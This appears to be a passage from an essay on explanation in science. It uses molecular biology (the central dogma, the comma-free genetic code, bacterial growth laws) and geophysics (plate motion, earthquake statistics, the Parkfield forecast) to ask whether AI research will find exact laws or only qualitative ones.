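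The principles also led Crick to propose a component that nobody knew existed. If RNA determines the order of the amino acids, something about RNA must distinguish one amino acid from another. RNA has sites where other bases can pair, but no cavities that would fit amino acids. Crick therefore proposed that each amino acid travels on an "adaptor", probably containing a few bases, and that a special enzyme joins the two. This is a fair description of transfer RNA, which Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik were isolating at about the same time.

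He got several details wrong. He thought that the RNA inside the ribosome carried the message, and he doubted that the RNA Hoagland's group had found could be the adaptor, because it seemed too long to pair quickly with the message. Only three of its bases pair with the codon. The two principles held despite these mistakes, much as the cell doctrine held despite Newell and Simon's mistake about the nucleus.

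### Reverse transcription and the central dogma

In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore reported that certain tumour viruses contain an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Nature* ran an article headed "Central dogma reversed". Crick (1970) replied in *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology* that he had never claimed such copying was impossible. With three kinds of molecule there are nine possible transfers of sequence, counting copies from one molecule to another of the same kind, and he had sorted them as follows:

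| Transfer | Crick's view in 1958 | Crick's view in 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA → DNA, DNA → RNA, RNA → protein | Probable | Happens in nearly all cells |
| RNA → RNA | Probable, because some viruses have only RNA | Happens in some infected cells |
| RNA → DNA | Possible, but no evidence | Happens in some infected cells |
| DNA → protein | Possible, but no evidence | Seen only in a special cell-free system |
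| Protein → DNA, protein → RNA, protein → protein | Impossible | Never seen |

Crick's 1958 article already allowed that transfer "from nucleic acid to nucleic acid" may be possible. That covers RNA to DNA, so reverse transcription did not require him to revise his claim. Watson's 1965 textbook had popularised a simpler version, DNA → RNA → protein, which left out the list of impossible transfers. Reverse transcription is an exception to Watson's version, but EBSCO's reference page *Central dogma of molecular biology* still presents it as a challenge to the original dogma.

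Crick ruled out only the transfers from protein because translating bases into amino acids takes a great deal of machinery, which was unlikely to be able to run backwards. A cell would need separate machinery for the reverse process, and nobody had seen any trace of it. Crick said that the discovery of a single type of present-day cell that carried out any of the three forbidden transfers would "shake the whole intellectual basis of molecular biology".

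A law of qualitative structure can therefore be precise enough to refute. The physical symbol system hypothesis lacked a method of detection, but anyone who can read the order of bases and amino acids can check whether one sequence has determined another.

Some cases are still awkward for the dogma. Prions are proteins that cause diseases such as scrapie in sheep by making other proteins take on their abnormal shape. As Cobb points out, this changes a protein's shape but not its sequence, so the dogma stands. Crick had defined information as sequence long before anyone understood prions, so this defence doesn't depend on redefining the term. Some bacteria pose a harder problem because they build short chains of amino acids, such as the antibiotic gramicidin S, on large enzymes whose arrangement fixes the order of the amino acids. A defender can answer that Crick meant unit-by-unit transfer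 of sequence, and nothing translates the enzyme's sequence that way. I think this answer is right, but it makes the dogma narrower than its name suggests.

### The comma-free code

Crick's principles left open which bases stand for which amino acid. There are only 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of bases, too few for twenty amino acids, so most theorists assumed triplets. But there are 64 triplets, which seemed too many. Theorists also did not know how a cell locates the start of each triplet, since the bases follow one another without gaps. For example, reading THEOLDDOGBIT in threes from the second letter gives HEO LDD OGB.

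*Comma-less Codes* (Crick, Griffith and Orgel, 1956), a note written for a small club of scientists interested in the code, solved both problems with one idea. In this scheme, some triplets stand for amino acids ("sense") and the others for nothing ("nonsense"). The sense triplets are chosen so that when any two of them stand side by side, the triplets straddling the join are always nonsense. Every message can then be read in only one way, and nothing has to mark the starting point.

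It remains to count how many sense triplets such a code can have. AAA cannot be one, because AAAAAA would also make sense to someone who started at the second or third letter. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60. These fall into sets of three rotations, such as AGU, GUA and UAG. If AGU makes sense, then AGUAGU contains GUA and UAG across the join, so both must be nonsense. At most one triplet from each set can therefore make sense:

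(64 − 4) / 3 = 20

This is exactly the number of amino acids.

The argument gives only an upper limit, so Crick and his colleagues also had to produce a code that reaches it. In one of their codes, the bases are ordered A, C, G, U, and a triplet xyz makes sense if x comes before y and z does not come after y. There are 1 × 2 such triplets with C in the middle, 2 × 3 with G and 3 × 4 with U, which makes twenty. No message has a second reading, because when one sense triplet, xyz, is followed by another, pqr, the overlapping triplets yzp and zpq do not make sense. For yzp to make sense, y would have to come before z, which the rule excludes. For zpq to make sense, q could not come after p, but it does, because pqr makes sense.

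The result is a theorem, so it is still true. In *Comma-Free Codes*, Golomb, Gordon and Welch gave an upper limit on the number of words in a comma-free code, for any word length and any alphabet. For three-letter words in an n-letter alphabet, the limit is (n³ − n)/3. The limit cannot always be reached: for two-letter words in a four-letter alphabet it is six, but Crick and colleagues found that only five are possible.

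The match with twenty was weaker evidence than it seemed, because other theories had also produced that number. The physicist George Gamow had proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped gaps between bases in DNA, and Roth, in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, explains how the 64 possible diamonds fall into exactly twenty classes. Gamow and Martynas Yčas later proposed that only the composition of a triplet matters and not its order, so that AAC and ACA mean the same. That gives 4 triplets with one kind of base, 12 with two and 4 with three, which is twenty again. When three incompatible theories all give the right number, the number cannot say much for any of them. (The comma-free code did have one advantage: Watson and Crick had drawn up their list of twenty amino acids before anyone thought of it, whereas Gamow had taken the first twenty from a list of 25.)

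Crick, Griffith and Orgel were cautious about their comma-free code. *Codes Without Commas* (1957) called the arguments for the code "too precarious for us to feel much confidence in it". A year later Crick wrote that the idea might be "complete nonsense" or "the heart of the matter". Others were less cautious, and according to Roth the code dominated thinking about the coding problem for the next few years.

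In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added artificial RNA whose bases were all U to an extract of broken cells that could still make protein. The extract produced only chains of phenylalanine. If the code uses triplets, UUU must stand for phenylalanine, but UUU is one of the four triplets that a comma-free code must exclude. Nirenberg first announced the result to a small audience at a congress in Moscow, then presented it to the whole congress at Crick's urging, as Caskey and Leder record in *The RNA code*.

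Crick had meanwhile found other evidence against his own code. Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961), in *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, studied a collection of about eighty mutants of a virus that infects bacteria. They supposed that each mutant had gained or lost a base in the same region of one gene. They called the gains + and the losses −, although the labels could have been the other way round. If translation starts at a fixed point and proceeds three bases at a time, one extra base shifts every later triplet, and the gene stops working. An extra base followed by a missing one garbles only the stretch between them. Three extra bases should also restore the rest of the message, because the shift is then a whole triplet.

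The viruses behaved this way. All 14 pairs of mutations with the same sign left the gene inactive. The theory predicted that 19 of 28 new pairings of + with − would give a working gene and the other 9 would not, and it was right about all 28. All six combinations of three mutations with the same sign gave a gene that worked at least in part. Under a comma-free code, a single extra base should have done less damage, because the original triplets after it would still have been the only ones that made sense.

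Crick and colleagues also argued that most triplets probably stand for some amino acid. If only 20 of the 64 did, the chance that five random triplets in a row all stood for amino acids would be (20/64)⁵, or about 0.3 per cent, and the garbled stretches seemed to be much longer than five triplets. By 1966 biologists had worked out what all 64 triplets do. Sixty-one stand for amino acids, with most amino acids having more than one triplet, and the other three end the chain.

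This is a good example of what Simon called premature formalisation. The mathematicians had assumed that nature would use the triplets neatly. In *Ode to the Code*, Hayes (2004) quotes Solomon Golomb's summary of the approach: "How would Nature have done it, if she were as clever as I?" The real code seems instead to be good at limiting the harm done by errors. Hayes describes a comparison with a million random codes in which only one did better at ensuring that errors replace an amino acid with another that mixes with water about as readily. But the result depends on the property chosen. In an earlier test using electric charge, more than half of the random codes did better than the real one.

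I don't think molecular biologists should have avoided mathematics. The experiments on the virus also depended on a formal argument, which treats + and − mutations as shifts and checks whether their sum is divisible by three. It led to predictions that nobody would have reached by listing parts. Unlike the comma-free code, this argument described a process the experimenters could interfere with. The comma-free code did no lasting damage, because it was precise enough for one experiment to refute it.

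### Schemas and theories of the middle range

Philosophers of science long modelled explanation on physics, where one derives an event from a law and initial conditions. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, argued that biologists usually explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism that produces it. A general theory in such a field often takes the form of a mechanism schema, an abstract description that researchers can fill in with particular parts and activities. Watson's DNA → RNA → protein is one of their examples.

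A biologist fills in the schema for a bacterium with the five steps given earlier. The same schema needs extra steps for a human cell, which cuts pieces out of the RNA copy, joins up the rest and moves the result out of the nucleus before ribosomes translate it. A description with gaps is called a mechanism sketch. Crick's 1958 account was a sketch because he knew what the adaptor had to do but not what it was. A sketch helps researchers work out what kind of part to look for.

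The cell doctrine describes only what living things consist of, while a schema also describes what produces what, and in which order. But Machamer and his colleagues' account fits Watson's arrows better than it fits Crick's dogma, which is a claim that certain mechanisms do not exist. Biologists also need general claims of this sort, and they cannot get them by describing a mechanism.

Kenneth Schaffner had made a related proposal about scope, arguing that most theories in biology and medicine are "theories of the middle range", a phrase he took from the sociologist Robert Merton. Such a theory is a family of overlapping models, each of which fits some organisms closely and others only roughly. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, a protein called a repressor blocks the genes for digesting lactose until lactose is present. Another repressor blocks the genes for making the amino acid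 tryptophan, but does so when tryptophan is present. A biologist who knows the lactose system has a good idea of what to look for in the tryptophan system, but would be wrong to expect tryptophan to switch the genes on.

### Could the laws of biology have been different?

In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, John Beatty (1995) argued that there are no laws of biology. On his view, a generalisation about living things either follows from mathematics, physics and chemistry or describes an outcome of evolution. Generalisations of the second kind are not laws, because a law of nature is supposed to hold necessarily, whereas evolution could have produced a different outcome and may still do so.

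The genetic code is a strong example for Beatty. Hayes puts the number of possible codes at about 10⁸³. Crick suggested that the one we have is a "frozen accident". He reasoned that once organisms depended on thousands of proteins, any change to the code would have altered nearly all of them and killed the organism. The code is not quite universal, though. In human mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy, UGA stands for tryptophan instead of ending the protein chain.

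Sandra Mitchell and James Woodward accept facts like these but argue that such generalisations can still explain. Mitchell, in *Pragmatic Laws* (1997), held that generalisations are stable to different degrees and that even the laws of physics depend on conditions. On her account, scientists need to know where a generalisation holds and how reliably. For Woodward, a generalisation explains if it continues to hold under some range of interventions on the things it relates, even if it fails outside that range.

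The genetic code passes Woodward's test easily. Since the late 1970s, drug makers have been able to produce human insulin by putting a gene for it into bacteria. This works because humans and bacteria use the same code, and it would work whether or not the code was an accident. Anyone who changes a codon can predict which amino acid will change. Beatty could agree with all of this and still not call the code a "law", so part of the disagreement is about the word.

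His thesis matters more when somebody wants to generalise to a new case. A biologist could not have predicted from the genetic code itself that mitochondria would be an exception. Contingent generalisations hold as far as the shared history extends, and biologists have to examine new cases to find out how far that is.

### A growth law for bacteria

So far this supports Simon, but molecular biology also has quantitative laws. In 1958, the year Crick's article appeared, Moselio Schaechter, Ole Maaløe and Niels Kjeldgaard reported that the size and composition of *Salmonella* cells depend on how fast the cells grow, and hardly at all on which food they are given. In *Interdependence of Cell Growth and Gene Expression* (2010), Matthew Scott, Terence Hwa and colleagues turned this kind of observation into equations for *E. coli*.

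The reasoning starts from the mechanism. Ribosomes make all of a cell's protein, including the protein in new ribosomes. If each working ribosome makes protein at the same speed, cells that grow twice as fast need twice as many working ribosomes for each gram of protein. This gives

φ = φ₀ + λ/κ

where φ is the share of the cell's protein that belongs to ribosomes, λ is the growth rate, κ depends on the speed of a ribosome, and φ₀ is the share that would remain at zero growth. With values close to those for *E. coli*, φ₀ = 0.07 and κ = 6 per hour, a culture that doubles every hour (λ = 0.69) should have about 19 per cent of its protein in ribosomes. One that doubles every half hour (λ = 1.39) should have about 30 per cent.

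Scott and his colleagues grew the bacteria on different foods and measured the ratio of RNA to protein, which indicates the ribosomal share because most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes. The results fell on a straight line. Mutants with slower ribosomes gave a steeper line, as the equation requires. Then they kept the food the same and slowed the ribosomes with the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Growth fell, but this time the ribosomal share rose, along the line

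φ = φmax − λ/ν

where ν measures how good the food is. The cells were compensating for blocked ribosomes by making more of them. Both equations have to hold at once, so the growth rate must be

λ = (φmax − φ₀) × κν/(κ + ν)

This leads to a prediction about something quite different. If an experimenter forces the cells to make a useless protein, that protein takes up part of the total, and less is left for everything else. When the useless share is U, growth should fall to

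λ = λ₀ × [1 − U/(φmax − φ₀)]

where λ₀ is the growth rate without it. Since φmax − φ₀ is about 0.48, a useless share of 12 per cent should slow growth by a quarter, and growth should stop when the share approaches half. The measurements agreed with this, although the constants came from the earlier experiments.

Later research has added to these laws and found limits to them. Conghui You and colleagues (2013) found that when the supply of carbon is poor, the share of protein made up of enzymes for breaking down food rises linearly as growth falls. Sheng Hui and colleagues (2015) measured about a thousand proteins and sorted them into six groups according to how each responds to different limits on growth. Xiongfeng Dai and colleagues (2016) showed that the speed of ribosomes varies. In very slow growth, they take roughly twice as long to add each amino acid, and many are inactive. The equations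 also apply only to cells in steady growth, and researchers have to measure the constants for each strain.

The growth laws are evidence that molecular biology is not a purely qualitative science. They replace thousands of proteins with a few totals, much as one thermometer per room is enough in Simon's building. But they would have been hard to interpret without the qualitative account. A biologist who did not know that ribosomes make protein could still have plotted the line, but would not have known why its slope changes in mutants with slow ribosomes. The equations also do not explain what any particular protein does, or why changing one amino acid in haemoglobin makes people ill.

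Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells die, argued for a different sort of formality in *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002). He imagined biologists trying to understand a broken transistor radio with their usual methods. They would buy many identical radios, remove one component at a time and name each component after what went wrong. They would produce a long catalogue and a diagram full of arrows, yet they still might not repair the radio, because a component could look normal but be out of tune. An engineer could repair it, because a circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives quantities. Lazebnik concluded that biologists need a formal language of this kind.

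His proposal does not belong clearly to either side of the argument between Simon and the theorists of learning mechanics. A circuit diagram is formal, and engineers calculate with it, but it describes one radio rather than stating a law about radios. The objection to arrows without numbers seems right for anything that depends on balance or feedback, but it is weaker for the genetic code, where knowing that UUU codes for phenylalanine is enough for most purposes.

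### From cells to networks

Nobody designed the parts of a cell or a trained network, which is the similarity that matters most to Beatty. Training keeps what lowers the loss, much as evolution kept what worked in cells. One should therefore expect generalisations about the insides of networks to depend on their history, meaning their data and training. Li and Webb's experiments offer some early evidence for this, since the mechanism their networks developed depended on how varied the training data were.

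Schaffner's middle range also seems to describe well what researchers have found so far. For example, the accounts of Llama3-70B and of Li and Webb's small networks share one step and differ in another. These accounts are overlapping models, so someone who knows one of them can make a useful guess about the next network, but the guess may be wrong.

But all known organisms descend from common ancestors, which is why a codon table worked out mainly in bacteria also applies to whales. People who study networks lack this advantage, because two networks that different companies train from random starting values have no common ancestor. If both contain the same mechanism, similar data or the same learning rule must have produced it twice, and each new architecture could break the pattern. The genetic code has hardly changed in billions of years, while engineers can replace an architecture in a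 few months, so researchers who use biological terms for the parts of a network cannot assume that those parts will be as stable as their biological counterparts.

Neural networks are much easier to examine and alter than cells. Crick and his colleagues never saw a base. They inferred that the genetic code uses triplets by observing which viruses grew on which bacteria. A researcher with a network's files can read every parameter, change any one of them, and run the same input again, so that any difference in the result comes from that change. The researcher can also repeat the training with different data, whereas nobody can repeat the evolution of the ribosome.

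This should make mechanisms easier to find, but finding them is still hard. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) followed up Lazebnik's joke in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated an old computer chip running three video games, which let them record and alter every transistor, and then applied standard methods from neuroscience. When they removed the transistors one at a time, they found some whose removal stopped only *Donkey Kong* from working. Each of these carries out some simple operation that the other games happened not to depend on, so it would be a mistake to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. Even with complete data and the freedom to do any experiment, Jonas and Kording could not work out the chip's known design using these methods.

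## Explanation in geophysics

Herbert Simon's other example was geophysics, the study of the earth by the methods of physics. In the 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon had used plate tectonics as their example from the earth sciences and called it "highly qualitative". That description fits the theory as most people learn it, but by then geophysicists had been using it for eight years to calculate the speed and direction of the plates. Part of the evidence that persuaded them was geometrical.

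### Rigid plates on a sphere

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler proved that a single turn about an axis through the centre of a sphere can move a rigid cap from any position on the surface to any other. The axis meets the surface at two points, the poles of the rotation, which usually differ from the earth's North and South Poles. McKenzie and Parker (1967), in *The North Pacific*, applied the theorem to the earth. They treated the plates as paving stones, large rigid regions with few earthquakes inside them, and tested the idea against the directions of slip in earthquakes around the North Pacific. EGU's *TS Must-Read* (2020), a reading group's post for the European Geosciences Union, recounts that Jason Morgan had described a similar approach, based on magnetic evidence, at a meeting in the spring of 1967. McKenzie had read the abstract, which was about something else, and missed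 the talk.

Morgan (1968), in *Rises, Trenches, Great Faults, and Crustal Blocks*, divided the earth's surface into about twenty blocks and assumed that each was perfectly rigid. If so, three numbers describe the motion of one plate relative to another: the latitude and longitude of the pole, and the angular speed ω. The speed at any point on their boundary is then

v = ωR sin θ

where R is the earth's radius, 6,371 km, and θ is the angle between the point and the pole, measured at the centre of the earth. Suppose two plates turn relative to each other at 0.75 degrees per million years, which is 0.0131 radians. At 90 degrees from the pole they move at 0.0131 × 6,371 = 83 km per million years, or 83 mm a year. At 30 degrees from the pole the sine is one half, so the speed is only about 42 mm a year.

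The formula can be checked because the sea floor records both the direction and the speed of the motion. New floor forms along mid-ocean ridges, which faults cut into short, offset pieces. The two plates slide past each other along these faults, so each fault has to follow a circle around the pole. A line drawn at right angles to a fault and continued around the globe must therefore pass through the pole. Morgan drew such lines for 18 faults in the Atlantic, and all but one passed through a small area near the southern tip of Greenland.

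The speed comes from magnetic stripes. As new sea floor cools, it records the direction of the earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times. The distance from the ridge to a reversal of known age gives the rate of spreading. With the pole at 58 degrees north, the position inferred from the faults, no single value of ω fitted the rates in both the north and the south Atlantic. Morgan moved the pole to 62 degrees, which the fault directions also allowed, and one curve then fitted both within the scatter of the data. This adjustment makes the agreement a little less impressive, but the 18 lines probably would not have met anywhere if the plates had been stretching or crumpling as they moved.

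As with near decomposability, a qualitative claim (that the Earth's surface consists of rigid plates) combines with a theorem to give an equation. *Plate Tectonics* (Wessel and Muller, 2015), a review of the field, treats rigidity and Euler's theorem together as central to the theory.

Newell and Simon expected the theory of plates to stay qualitative because plates vary so much, but the formula weakens that argument. Plates differ in size, thickness, age and whether they carry a continent, and none of these properties appears in the formula. It requires plates to be alike in only one respect, and only approximately. The variety of a system's parts is therefore a poor guide to whether an equation exists, at least until somebody has decided what the equation should describe. The faults of the Atlantic floor do not appear to follow an equation when drawn on an ordinary map.

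### Satellite measurements and the limits of rigidity

Because rotations add, geophysicists can predict motions that nobody has measured. The rotation of the Pacific plate relative to Africa is the rotation of the Pacific relative to North America plus that of North America relative to Africa. Morgan used such a sum to estimate how Antarctica moves relative to Africa. He also saw that these sums could test whether plates are rigid, since two routes between the same pair of rigid plates should give the same answer. He did not expect plates to be perfectly rigid, and he mentioned the African rift valleys as a likely exception.

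Satellites later provided a more direct test. DeMets, Gordon and Argus built a model of 25 plates that cover 97 per cent of the earth's surface (*Geologically current plate motions*, 2010). They fitted it to 1,696 spreading rates, 163 fault directions and 56 earthquake slip directions, and used satellite positioning (GPS) for only six of the smaller plates. The spreading rates average the motion over the past 0.8 to 3 million years, while GPS measures it over a few years. For 11 pairs of major plates that are separating at ocean ridges, the mean difference between the model and GPS was 1.1 mm a year. The root-mean-square difference, in which differences of opposite sign do not cancel, was 2.9 mm a year.

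California was a harder test, because DeMets and colleagues used no data from the boundary between the Pacific and North American plates. They predicted the motion there by adding rotations across other boundaries, for instance from the Pacific plate to Antarctica, Africa and then North America. GPS gives 49.4 mm a year for central California, and the prediction differed from it by 2.6 mm, or about 5 per cent. This is remarkably accurate for a route that goes most of the way round the world. But the difference is larger than the estimated error, so something in the model is slightly wrong.

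Part of the improvement over earlier models came from correcting the magnetic record. Lava spreads over a few kilometres before it cools, so the edges of the magnetic stripes lie too far from the ridge, and the distance measured across it is about 2 km too large. This adds 2.6 mm a year to the apparent spreading rate over 0.78 million years, and 0.6 mm a year over 3.16 million years. Without the correction, the model's total squared misfit to the GPS rotations would have been 2.7 times as large. The estimated rates also depend on the dates of the magnetic reversals. DeMets, Gordon and colleagues (1994), in *Effect of Recent Revisions to the Geomagnetic Reversal Time Scale*, had to modify their previous model when other scientists revised those dates. The accuracy of an exact law is therefore limited by the measurements that go into it, some of which depend on other parts of the science.

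The largest errors were at three boundaries where plates converge: India with Eurasia, Arabia with Eurasia, and the Nazca plate, under the eastern Pacific, with South America. There the model's rates exceeded the GPS rates by about 6 to 8 mm a year. Those plates may have slowed recently, which would be consistent with rigidity, or the GPS rates may be inaccurate because these plates have few stations. However, if plates are rigid, their relative velocities around a point where three of them meet must add up to zero, and near the Galápagos Islands the sum is 14 mm a year. DeMets and colleagues suspect that at least one of the plates there is deforming, possibly because it shrinks as it cools.

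Elsewhere a plate may have no sharp edge. Under the Indian Ocean, broad zones deform slowly between more nearly rigid regions, and geophysicists have had to divide the old Australian plate into three. They have done the same with the African plate. This resembles defending a qualitative law by changing its definitions, because each new plate adds three adjustable numbers that can be used to remove a mismatch with the data. But adding a plate also leads to further predictions that can be tested. As predicted, earthquakes occur along the boundaries between the new Australian plates, and the ground slips in the expected direction.

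Morgan illustrated rigidity with three Pacific islands, Guadalupe, Wake and Tahiti. He supposed that if surveyors measured the distances between them to the nearest centimetre, and again several years later, they would find no change. Geodesists have since found that Guadalupe moves about 2 mm a year relative to the older part of the Pacific plate, though the uncertainty is more than half that. At this rate it would move one centimetre in about five years. DeMets and colleagues conclude that the rigid plate approximation "continues to be tremendously useful" although the plates measurably deform.

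### Motion without forces

The formula describes how the plates move but not what moves them, and Morgan treated these as separate questions. He noticed that ridges tend to lie almost at right angles to the direction of spreading. He remarked that geometry doesn't require this, so the reason must lie in the forces.

Geophysicists have understood the forces more slowly and less completely. One early proposal was that plumes of hot rock rising from deep in the earth push the plates from below. In 1975 Donald Forsyth and Seiya Uyeda compared the plates and found that those with long edges sinking into the interior move fastest. Most geophysicists now think that the weight of these sinking edges supplies much of the force, but they still argue about the rest, and they cannot say with confidence why a particular plate speeds up or slows down. The Nazca plate's average rate over the past three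 million years exceeds its GPS rate by 14 mm a year, while its average over the past 0.78 million years exceeds it by 7 mm, which suggests a steady slowdown. Giampiero Iaffaldano and colleagues proposed in 2006 that the growing weight of the Andes has increased the friction on the plate as it slides underneath them. DeMets and colleagues add that the plate should then push harder against South America and slow the opening of the southern Atlantic. The GPS rate there is indeed 3.7 mm a year lower than the geological one, which is encouraging but far from enough to establish a general theory.

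In the 1920s Alfred Wegener's critics rejected continental drift partly because he could name no force strong enough to move a continent. Forty years later the forces were still obscure, but geologists accepted the motion because the geometry fitted so well. They could use it without knowing its cause. Atwater (1970), for example, assumed that the floor of the central Pacific had stayed rigid and worked backwards from its magnetic stripes and faults to the positions of ridges that have since disappeared. Deep learning theorists are in a similar position, since they have scaling laws but no agreed explanation of them. Geophysicists, however, could at least explain why the equation for plate motion has the form it does, because that follows from rigidity.

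### Counting earthquakes

Plate motion explains why earthquakes are common in California and rare in Kansas, but it does not give their number or their sizes. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found that the numbers follow a simple rule:

log N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a region each year, and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a depends on how active the region is, while b is usually close to 1, so each one-unit increase in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. On average, a region with a = 6 and b = 1 has 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year, ten of magnitude 5 or more a year, and one of magnitude 7 or more every ten years.

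Fusakichi Omori had found another regularity in 1894, in records of the aftershocks that follow a large earthquake. Their rate falls roughly in proportion to the time that has passed:

n(t) = K/(t + c)

Here t is the time since the main shock, K depends mainly on its size, and c is a short delay that matters only at the start. Later versions raise the denominator to a power, which is usually near 1. If there are 50 aftershocks on the first full day, there will be about five on the tenth day and one every two days by the hundredth.

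These are quantitative laws about populations, like the insurer's tables in Weaver's account of disorganised complexity. They serve the same purpose. If earthquakes above a certain size occur independently at an average rate, and the expected number in some period is N, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−N)

In the region above, the expected number of magnitude 7 earthquakes in 30 years is three, so the chance of at least one is 95 per cent. An engineer can use such figures, with estimates of how strongly the ground will shake, to decide how strong a bridge must be without knowing which fault will break or when.

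The method's weakness is its reliance on extrapolation. Catalogues contain many small earthquakes and few large ones, so a forecaster often estimates the rate of large ones by extending the line. With 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, the estimated rate for magnitude 7 is four times as high if b is 0.9 as it is if b is 1.1. The line must also end somewhere, because a fault of limited length cannot produce an earthquake of unlimited size. To judge where, a forecaster has to examine the geology of the particular faults.

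### The Parkfield forecast

Geophysicists hoped to do better than this on one short stretch of the San Andreas fault, near Parkfield, California. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) listed earthquakes of about magnitude 6 there in 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, and noted that the great earthquake of 1857 had probably also begun nearby. The mean interval was 21.9 years. The last two earthquakes were nearly identical, down to a magnitude 5.1 foreshock 17 minutes before each.

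They also had a mechanism. The fault slips steadily on one side of Parkfield and beneath it, while the Parkfield section sticks. Bakun and Lindh assumed that strain builds up there at a rate equivalent to 2.8 cm of slip a year and that each earthquake releases 60 cm. Dividing one by the other gives 21 years. In their model an outside disturbance could set off an earthquake early, but none could be late, because the fault would have reached its breaking point. They thought that a strong foreshock had done this in 1934, and so they left that year out when they fitted a straight line to the dates:

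| Earthquake | Date on the line | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1857.9 | 1857.0 |
| 2 | 1879.6 | 1881.1 |
| 3 | 1901.3 | 1901.2 |
| 4 | 1923.0 | 1922.2 |
| 5 | 1944.7 | 1934.4 (left out) |
| 6 | 1966.4 | 1966.5 |
| 7 | 1988.1 | 2004.7 |

The forecast put the earthquake at 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, with 95 per cent confidence, but it came on 28 September 2004.

Leaving out 1934 made the forecast range much narrower. With all six dates, the same calculation gives roughly 1983 ± 17 years, a range that still ends before the 2004 earthquake. Bakun and Lindh had some evidence that the 1934 earthquake was triggered early, so the decision was not unreasonable, but the narrow range depended on a judgement about one of the six events.

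Even a successful forecast would have been only moderate evidence for the model. If earthquakes at Parkfield came at random, averaging one every 21.9 years, the chance of one between August 1985 and the end of 1992 would have been about 29 per cent. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, also argue that the prediction was vague enough in several respects that a chance event had a reasonable probability of satisfying it. They add that the general idea behind it, that a fault section tends to repeat its own characteristic earthquake, has failed comprehensive tests. Official hazard calculations still use modified versions of this idea, which have more adjustable numbers and are harder to refute.

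The physical assumptions did badly too. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report several calculations showing that the fault had built up enough strain to repeat the slip of 1966 long before 2004. The 2004 earthquake was again of magnitude 6, though the long wait might have suggested a larger one. A nearby earthquake in 1983 may have relieved some of the stress, but by most estimates that would explain a delay of only a few years.

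Geophysicists had surrounded the fault with instruments to look for warning signs, and some could detect a change in rock volume of about one part in a billion. The instruments recorded nothing unusual before the earthquake, and this time there was no magnitude 5 foreshock. The slip that started the earthquake probably began on a patch less than 30 metres across. William Bakun had written the original forecast with one co-author. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that reliable short-term prediction "still is not achievable".

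The forecast was right about the place and the size, which are closer to qualitative claims about how the fault is built. It was wrong about the date, which was the only thing the equation had added. An equation can be wrong even when it has a physical explanation, and five or six events are too few to test whether it is.

Forecasters have since concentrated on probabilities. The United States Geological Survey now publishes forecasts after most earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the country, giving the chance of aftershocks of various sizes over the next day, week, month and year. These forecasts combine Omori's law with Gutenberg and Richter's. Italy and New Zealand have similar systems. For longer periods, a group of Californian and federal scientists estimated in 2014 that the San Francisco region had a 72 per cent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more within 30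 years. A single outcome is not enough to test such a figure, but forecasters who publish hundreds of probabilities can check whether events they gave a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten.

### Testing models of open systems

Many questions about the earth are too particular for any general law. Someone who wants to know whether waste from a factory will reach a well has to build a numerical model of the ground between them. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that it is impossible to verify such models, meaning to establish that they are true. Natural systems are never closed, so something the modeller left out may always affect the result. Different models can also give the same results, so agreement with observation only partly confirms a model. Inferring that a model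 is true because its prediction was correct is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

Groundwater shows how serious the problem of competing models can be. In a simple aquifer at steady state, the height of the water depends on the ratio of how much rain soaks in to how easily water passes through the rock. If a modeller doubles both, the predicted well levels stay the same, but the water flows twice as fast. Two models could therefore match every well reading while one predicts that the waste will arrive in 20 years and the other in 40.

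Groundwater modellers had made a similar point. *Ground-water models* (1993) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that scientists can invalidate a theory but never validate it. It adds that the public takes "validated" to mean "correct", whatever caveats the modellers attach. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) describes disagreement in the literature, with some modellers considering validation essential and others considering it impossible.

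Part of this disagreement is about the word "validation". Hamilton, for instance, uses it to mean assessing how far a model is well founded and fulfils its purpose. Validating a model in this sense does not require proving that it is true. The aquifer model might be good for deciding how deep to dig a well but useless for estimating when the waste will arrive. Someone could test it for the second purpose by putting a harmless dye in the ground and timing its arrival.

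The reply seems partly right. The logical part of Oreskes and her colleagues' argument applies to every empirical theory, including the law of plate motion, so it can't be a special reason to distrust numerical models. The reply is weaker against their more specific argument from open systems. It works well for weather forecasts, which meteorologists can check every day. But a store of radioactive waste has to stay sealed for ten thousand years, and a model's successful predictions over ten years show little about the rest. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that the main value of models is heuristic, meaning that they guide further investigation. Newell and Simon said something similar about germ theory, although these models consist of equations.

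### One planet and many networks

Geophysics has a qualitative picture, a law of plate motion and earthquake statistics because geologists need them for different questions. A geologist can use the picture to explain why the Andes have volcanoes and the law to calculate how fast the Atlantic is widening, but needs the statistics to estimate how often Chile will have a severe earthquake. This combination doesn't support Simon's forecast that AI will have little besides laws of qualitative structure. Having one exact law also hasn't made the rest of the science exact. The plates' motion past Parkfield is known to within a few millimetres a year, but this didn't help anyone predict the year of the earthquake there.

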